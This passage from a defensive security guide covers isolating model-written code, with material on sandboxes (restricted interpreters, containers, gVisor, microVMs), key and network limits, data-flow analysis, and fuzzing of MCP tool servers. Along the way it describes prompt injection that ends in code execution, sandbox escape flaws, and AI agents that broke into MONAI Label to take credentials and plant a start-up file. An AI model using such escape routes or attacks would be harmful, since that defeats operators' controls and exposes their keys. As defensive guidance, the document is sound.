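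| Command injection | A list of arguments, with no shell | The program that receives the arguments may itself run commands |
| Template injection | A template written by the developer, with outside text inserted as a value | A publisher's chat template still needs a sandboxed engine |
| Path traversal | A file name chosen by the server | Functions that read files need their own check |
| Server-side request forgery | A list of permitted destinations, checked again after a redirect | A permitted site may return hostile text |
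| Missing login | A login check on every endpoint unless the developer exempts it | Exempted endpoints, and stolen accounts |

The last fix changes what happens when a developer forgets something. In many programs, each endpoint has its own login check, and an endpoint without one is open. The alternative is to check every request in one place:

```python
PUBLIC = {"login", "health"}

def handle(request):
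    endpoint = find_endpoint(request)
    if endpoint.name not in PUBLIC and not has_valid_login(request):
        return refuse(request)
    return endpoint.run(request)
```

A new endpoint now requires a login by default. If it should have been public, users will get an error and complain. When developers had to add the login check to each endpoint themselves, a missing check caused no errors, so they might not notice it until an attacker did.

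A team can also write an automatic test that calls every endpoint without a login and compares those that respond with the list of endpoints meant to be public. This would have caught Langflow's unauthenticated code-validation endpoint in 2025. It wouldn't have caught the flaw in Langflow's public workflows, because that endpoint had to work without a login and the flaw was in the input it accepted.

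Data-only formats are also useful for passing results from a sandbox to the program that uses it. Hugging Face's smolagents, a library for agents that write Python, can run the agent's code on a remote machine. If the results came back as pickle, hostile code in the sandbox could return an object that called a function outside it. Hugging Face's *Python code executors* explains that smolagents uses JSON by default and raises an error if it can't convert a result safely. Developers can turn pickle back on, but Hugging Face advises this only if they fully trust the remote environment, and sandboxes are normally used for code that isn't trusted.

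### Why a restricted interpreter is the weakest barrier

A restricted interpreter, such as the one in smolagents, runs code inside the application's own process but blocks certain imports and functions. Hugging Face warns that the smolagents interpreter "is not a security sandbox". OSV's *PYSEC-2026-542* (2026) describes an escape from it in version 1.14.0, with a severity of 9.9. Attackers could run arbitrary code through modules and functions that the interpreter allowed.

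The hostile code runs in the same process as the application's keys, open files and database connections, so an attacker who finds one route the developer forgot to block can access everything the application can. Hugging Face's *smolagents documentation* says the only secure way to run model-written code is to isolate it from the local environment.

A flaw in n8n shows how much it matters where code runs. In n8n's Code node, users write JavaScript or Python, and a program called a task runner executes it. In internal mode, the runner operates on the same machine and under the same user account as n8n, which n8n's *Set up task runners* calls "insecure by design". In external mode, the runner has its own container.

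CVE-2026-27494 let anyone who could edit n8n workflows escape the restrictions on Python code. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27494 Detail*, the attacker could take over the whole n8n host in internal mode, which was the default. In external mode, the attacker might reach only other tasks on the same runner. n8n now recommends external mode for production and plans to remove internal mode.

### Containers, gVisor, small virtual machines and WebAssembly

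The stronger barriers differ mainly in how they deal with the kernel, the central part of an operating system. A program uses system calls to get files, memory and network connections from the kernel. A program that exploits a flaw in the kernel can take control of the whole machine.

- **A container** gives code its own view of files, processes and the network, but all containers on a machine share the host's kernel.
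- **gVisor** is a user-space kernel, an ordinary program that answers most of the code's system calls itself, so that few reach the host's kernel.
- **A small virtual machine**, or microVM, has a separate kernel. Firecracker and Kata Containers both work this way.
- **WebAssembly** is a compact instruction format that runs in a very small virtual machine of its own. *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025) notes that a WebAssembly program can't interact with its surroundings by default.

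WebAssembly often runs inside the application's process, as a restricted interpreter does, but it is much safer. WebAssembly code starts with a separate block of memory and no access to outside functions, and the developer adds the few it needs. With a restricted interpreter, the developer starts with a full programming language and tries to remove the dangerous parts.

The start-up times in the table come from *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), which presents a competing product called Edera. They cover starting a complete container, so they are longer than the times virtual machine makers usually quote for the machine alone.

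| Barrier | Start-up time | Other costs | What an attacker needs to get out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restricted interpreter | Almost none | Rejects some legitimate code | One overlooked object or module |
| Container (Docker) | 0.57 s | Few | A flaw in the host's kernel or the container software |
| gVisor | 0.68 s | Slower file and network access, and some programs don't work | A flaw in gVisor |
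| Small virtual machine | 1.9 s (Kata), 2.4 s (Firecracker) | Memory for a second kernel | A flaw in the software that runs the virtual machine |
| WebAssembly | Not measured | Programs and libraries need a WebAssembly version | A flaw in the WebAssembly engine, or a dangerous function that the developer added |

*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five sandbox products and counted the CVEs in their underlying software over the 24 months to May 20, 2026.

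| Software | Type | CVEs | Could let code out of the sandbox |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| runc | Container | 4 | 4 |
| gVisor | User-space kernel | 3 | 0 |
| Firecracker | Small virtual machine | 2 | 2 |
| Cloud Hypervisor | Small virtual machine | 2 | 1 |
| libkrun | Small virtual machine | 0 | 0 |

These counts are too small to rank the products. The zero for libkrun probably means few people have looked for flaws, since its developers don't fuzz it. Nobody had published a complete escape for two of the three virtual-machine flaws. The Linux kernel's total of roughly 3,500 CVEs over the same period is more useful. Hostile code in a container can try to exploit any of them that an ordinary program can trigger. In a virtual machine, it would mostly be attacking the guest's kernel, and gVisor passes the host kernel few of the system calls needed to exploit them.

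How a product configures and updates its isolation software can matter as much as which type it uses. Daytona, the container product in the comparison, runs its containers in Docker's privileged mode, which switches off several protections. Operators couldn't add five of the seven safeguards that Andronchik and Lokhmakov tried. Arrakis, which uses virtual machines, had last updated Cloud Hypervisor in February 2025, so it can't have included the fix for the escape flaw disclosed in May 2026. Operators choosing a sandbox should therefore check how quickly a product adopts security fixes.

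An ordinary container is a reasonable minimum for code that only trusted colleagues write. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) recommends gVisor or a small virtual machine when strangers' text can influence the code, because a single kernel flaw is enough to escape from a container. *SideKernel* (2026) notes that Amazon uses Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines, for its Lambda and Fargate services.

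### How much slower is a sandbox?

Isolating code usually adds less delay than people expect, and often less than downloading software. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) timed a new container that needed three common Python packages and had nothing stored locally. It was ready in 17.4 seconds, 15.0 of which were spent downloading and unpacking the packages. A sandbox restored from a saved copy, with one package already in memory, was ready in 0.29 to 0.42 seconds.

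The delay matters for very short jobs. *Sandlock* (2026) points out that containers and virtual machines add a lot of overhead to a Python call that takes 50 milliseconds. Starting a Firecracker container for each call would take about 48 times as long as the call itself. To avoid this delay, an operator can keep a few sandboxes running in reserve, as long as each one serves a single session, because a sandbox shared by several users can leak one person's data to the next.

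*Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each network connection, at most 1% of the 500 to 3,000 milliseconds the agents' models took to answer. Sequential file reads were 20% to 40% slower, which could matter for a database but hardly affected the agents. gVisor's own published measurements are a poor guide because they were about six years old in August 2026, according to a reply to Junior's *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results* (2026).

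### Limits on connections, keys and accounts

A sandbox doesn't protect anything the operator puts inside it. Code that can read a provider key and contact the internet can send the key to an attacker, even from a virtual machine.

**Outgoing connections.** The safest rule is to block all outgoing connections except those on a short list. The sales chatbot, for example, needs to reach only its model provider and the sales database. If only those are allowed, an intruder can't fetch credentials from the cloud's internal address, download more tools or open a connection back to their own machine, as the AI agents did after breaking into MONAI Label. An intruder with an account on a permitted service may still be able to send data out through it. *Sandlock* suggests narrower rules that also cover the type of request and the path, so that code could read from one part of a site but not upload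 anything.

**Credentials.** A stolen permanent key works until somebody notices the theft, which might take weeks. A key that expires after an hour stops working within an hour of the theft, unless the attacker is still on the server and can request another. Narrow permissions limit what the attacker can do in the meantime, and a spending limit on a provider key caps the bill.

Keeping the provider key out of the sandbox is safer still. A gateway outside the sandbox can add the key to approved requests, so the code can call the model without having access to the key. The gateway then holds all the keys, so it needs strong protection itself, as the LiteLLM cases showed.

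**Running the program under a non-root account** makes it harder for an intruder to change the rest of the machine. It doesn't protect keys that the program itself has to read, such as those on Sysdig's Langflow decoys.

n8n's *Harden task runners* recommends an account with almost no rights, a read-only file system with a small temporary folder, and a container image that has no shell or package manager. A read-only file system would probably have blocked the last stage of the MONAI Label attack, in which the agents planted a file that Python runs at start-up.

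### Finding flaws with data-flow analysis

Sun and colleagues designed the first stage of VIPER-MCP, the scanner for tool servers, to use data-flow analysis and raise an alert only if no cleaning step lies on the path from source to sink. A second pass finds the smallest function around the source, which identifies the tool that an attacker would have to get the model to call.

Data-flow analysis tends to produce false alarms because, as *ZeroFalse* (2025) explains, the tools often assume that every path through the code is possible. Here is a simple case:

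```python
parts = [message, "north"]
region = parts[1]
```

The value of `region` is always "north", but an analyser that marks the whole list as untrusted because it contains a user's message will flag every use of `region` as dangerous. A less cautious analyser would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real flaws.

*ZeroFalse* tests a compromise in which a language model reviews each of the analyser's alerts along with the evidence for it. Reasoning models and prompts written for the specific CWE removed many false alarms without losing real findings. This seems a sensible way to use a model, because the analyser still determines which paths get examined.

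### Fuzzing the boundary between model and tool

Fuzzing tests a program by running it on many generated inputs. Most fuzzers look for crashes, but an AI tool can breach security without crashing. For example, a tool that should read only files in its workspace may open a password file, return the contents and report success.

*ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel et al., 2026) tests tools against the description each tool gives the model. If an argument is described as "a path within the workspace", ToFu sends paths that lead outside it and watches which files the tool opens. A language model chooses from 74 prepared checks and suggests starting inputs, but it doesn't decide whether a result is a flaw.

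ToFu spent 60 seconds on each tool in 273 MCP servers, with longer runs on 34 of them, and reported 508 possible flaws. The researchers reviewed them all by hand and found that 103 (20.3%) were false alarms and 152 were duplicates. The other 253 were real, and 118 of the servers (43%) had at least one.

| Confirmed flaw | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Reflected output, where hostile text comes back unchanged | 115 |
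| Path traversal | 64 |
| Log injection, where outside text can create false log entries | 58 |
| Server-side request forgery | 7 |
| Data exfiltration | 5 |
| Command injection | 3 |
| Leftover temporary file | 1 |

Only the three command injections clearly let an attacker run commands on the server. Some of the path traversal flaws may also allow this if the tool can write files. Reflected output and log injection make up 68% of the total and are usually less serious, so the 43% is not the share of servers an attacker could take over.

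Ananto and colleagues also ran five other analysers on the same 273 servers.

| Analyser | Method | Servers flagged | Also flagged by ToFu |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | AI review of each tool's code | 119 | 71 |
| ToFu | Fuzzing | 118 | – |
| CodeQL | Data-flow analysis and other code rules | 95 | 56 |
| ToolFuzz | An AI agent tries out the tools | 92 | 56 |
| VIPER-MCP | Data-flow analysis, then an AI agent attempts the attack | 48, of which 11 confirmed | 36, of which 7 confirmed |
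| Cisco's MCP Scanner | Rules and an AI check of descriptions and code | 46 | 23 |

The table shows that the methods' findings overlap only partly. The other analysers flagged 88 servers that ToFu didn't. In about 63% of such cases, the server failed to start, hung or rejected every input before its main code ran, which doesn't affect a tool that only reads the code. The table can't be used to rank the methods, because only ToFu's results went through a full manual review. It also gives no detection rates, because nobody knows how many flaws the 273 servers contain.

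VIPER-MCP did worse here than in its developers' own test. It confirmed 11 exploits, while ToFu found 74 flaws of the three kinds VIPER-MCP looks for. Four of the 11 were in tools meant to run code or commands, so they arguably weren't flaws. On one server, its AI agent tested for request forgery with a harmless public address and concluded that nothing was wrong. ToFu's developers also have an interest in the comparison, so VIPER-MCP's actual performance may fall between the two results.

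Teams that try fuzzing should run it more than once, since only 342 of roughly 430 candidate flaws appeared in all three repeat runs. They should also run it in a sandbox, because four servers interfered with the researchers' machine during the tests, and one of them deleted files outside its workspace.

### How good is AI code review?

The results depend heavily on the model and on what the researchers count as correct. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) tested three open-source models on 224 files and describes their accuracy as "disastrously low". The best of them, qwen2.5, is now an old model. But a 2024 study, cited in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026), found that seven models consistently did better than static analysis tools at spotting security defects during code review.

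*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) concludes that AI agents and static analysis find different flaws. Snyk sells a static analysis tool and used its findings as the right answers, so the tool scored 100% by design. The agents' extra findings included false alarms and some flaws that Snyk's tool had probably missed.

There is a fairly strong case for using both static analysis and AI review. Static analysis produces the same results each time, so a team can run it on every change and block a release when a new alert appears. An AI reviewer can notice a missing permission check or a misleading tool description, neither of which shows up as a path from source to sink. AI agents can also propose repairs, though in tests they fixed only some of the flaws. A person should decide about any finding that involves a code-running function, since these are usually few enough to check by hand.

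### Putting a workflow builder online in a week

Suppose three people have to get Langflow running by Friday. Colleagues in two offices will build workflows, and one workflow will serve as a sales chatbot on the company's website. The table ranks the steps by how many additional attack routes each one blocks or restricts per hour of work. The hours are illustrative and assume the company already has a VPN, a private connection that staff log in to.

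| Step | Hours | Attack routes it deals with | Routes per hour | Risk that remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Make the builder reachable only through the VPN | 1 | Strangers using a new flaw, an old flaw or a weak login | 3 | Staff accounts, staff browsers and customers' messages |
| 2. Install the newest version with safe settings | 1 | A hostile web page acting through an administrator's browser, and a colleague exceeding their permissions | 2 | Flaws that nobody has fixed yet, and anyone allowed to edit workflows |
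| 3. Leave out blocks that run model-written code | 1 | Prompt injection that ends in code execution | 1 | Code that staff write or import |
| 4. Create separate keys with few rights and a spending limit | 2 | Large bills on stolen provider keys, and access to other systems with stolen cloud keys | 1 | Misuse of the keys within their limits |
| 5. Restrict outgoing connections | 3 | Theft of the cloud machine's credentials, and downloads of attackers' tools | 0.7 | Data sent out through a permitted service |
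| 6. Use a non-root container with a read-only file system | 2 | Planting a file that runs at start-up | 0.5 | Flaws in the host's kernel |
| 7. Run the container under gVisor | 4 | Most escapes through the kernel | 0.25 | Flaws in gVisor, and anything the builder is allowed to do |

The VPN comes first because it also protects against flaws that nobody has reported. Attackers tried to exploit one Langflow flaw about 20 hours after it was published, while organisations take a median of about 20 days to install patches, according to Sysdig figures in Infosecurity Magazine's *Hackers Exploit Critical Langflow Bug in Just 20 Hours*. The chatbot can still be public. The website's server passes customers' messages to the finished workflow over the private connection, so customers never contact Langflow directly.

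In the second step, the team should check these settings:

```text
LANGFLOW_AUTO_LOGIN=false
LANGFLOW_SUPERUSER_PASSWORD=<a long random password>
LANGFLOW_SECRET_KEY=<a long random key>
LANGFLOW_ENABLE_SIGNUP=false
LANGFLOW_CORS_ORIGINS=<the builder's own address>
```

Langflow's *API keys and authentication* says that official packages now have auto-login off, and that Langflow won't start without an administrator password when auto-login is off. But a settings file from an older installation can turn auto-login back on, and switching it off doesn't cancel existing sessions or keys. The last two lines change defaults that are still permissive. By default, anyone who can reach the server can register an account, although it stays inactive until an administrator approves it, and Langflow accepts requests with login details from pages on any website.

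These settings don't limit what code a colleague can run in the editor, and Langflow's *Security* makes the operator responsible for isolating users. The team should give editing rights only to people it would trust with the server's passwords.

The third and fourth steps have the same rate. Leaving out the code-running blocks comes before the key limits because it removes a flaw, while the limits only reduce the damage. Sandboxing with gVisor is the strongest barrier in the list, but it comes last because attackers on Langflow servers mostly took keys that Langflow itself could read, so they didn't need to break out through the kernel. gVisor's *Production guide* likewise advises operators to reduce what outsiders can reach before adding a sandbox.

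The order depends on the team's situation. Without an existing VPN, the first step might take a full day, and its rate would fall to about 0.4. It should probably still come first, because it covers the most dangerous attack routes and the count treats all routes as equal. If the team can't avoid running model-written code, the third step no longer applies and gVisor moves up, since hostile code would then be expected. Afterwards, the team also needs perhaps an hour a week for updates.

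### Do these controls slow delivery too much?

These steps can delay a launch and break something that works. gVisor doesn't support every program, and when connections are restricted, someone has to approve an address each time a colleague adds a new service. Scanners also take up time with false alarms, which made up about one in five of ToFu's reports.

In the example, though, the seven steps take 14 hours, or about 12% of the 120 hours that three people work in a week. The first three steps take three hours and deal with six of the 12 attack routes. A team that can't spare two days can launch with those three and do the rest in the following weeks, provided the server holds few valuable keys until they are finished.

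These hours are estimates, and none of the sandbox or scanner studies measured how much longer a team takes to release a product. The harm from skipping the steps is also uncertain, because many servers are never seriously attacked. But after a break-in, the team has to replace every key the server held, find out what the intruder did with them and rebuild the machine, which could easily take longer than two days.

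Some controls aren't worth the effort for a prototype. n8n accepts that a team might skip the separate container to save hosting costs if the server is isolated and contains only trusted or invented data. The same reasoning applies to most of the later steps in the table. The exception should end when somebody connects the prototype to real customer data. The easiest way to ensure this is never to give the prototype real keys.
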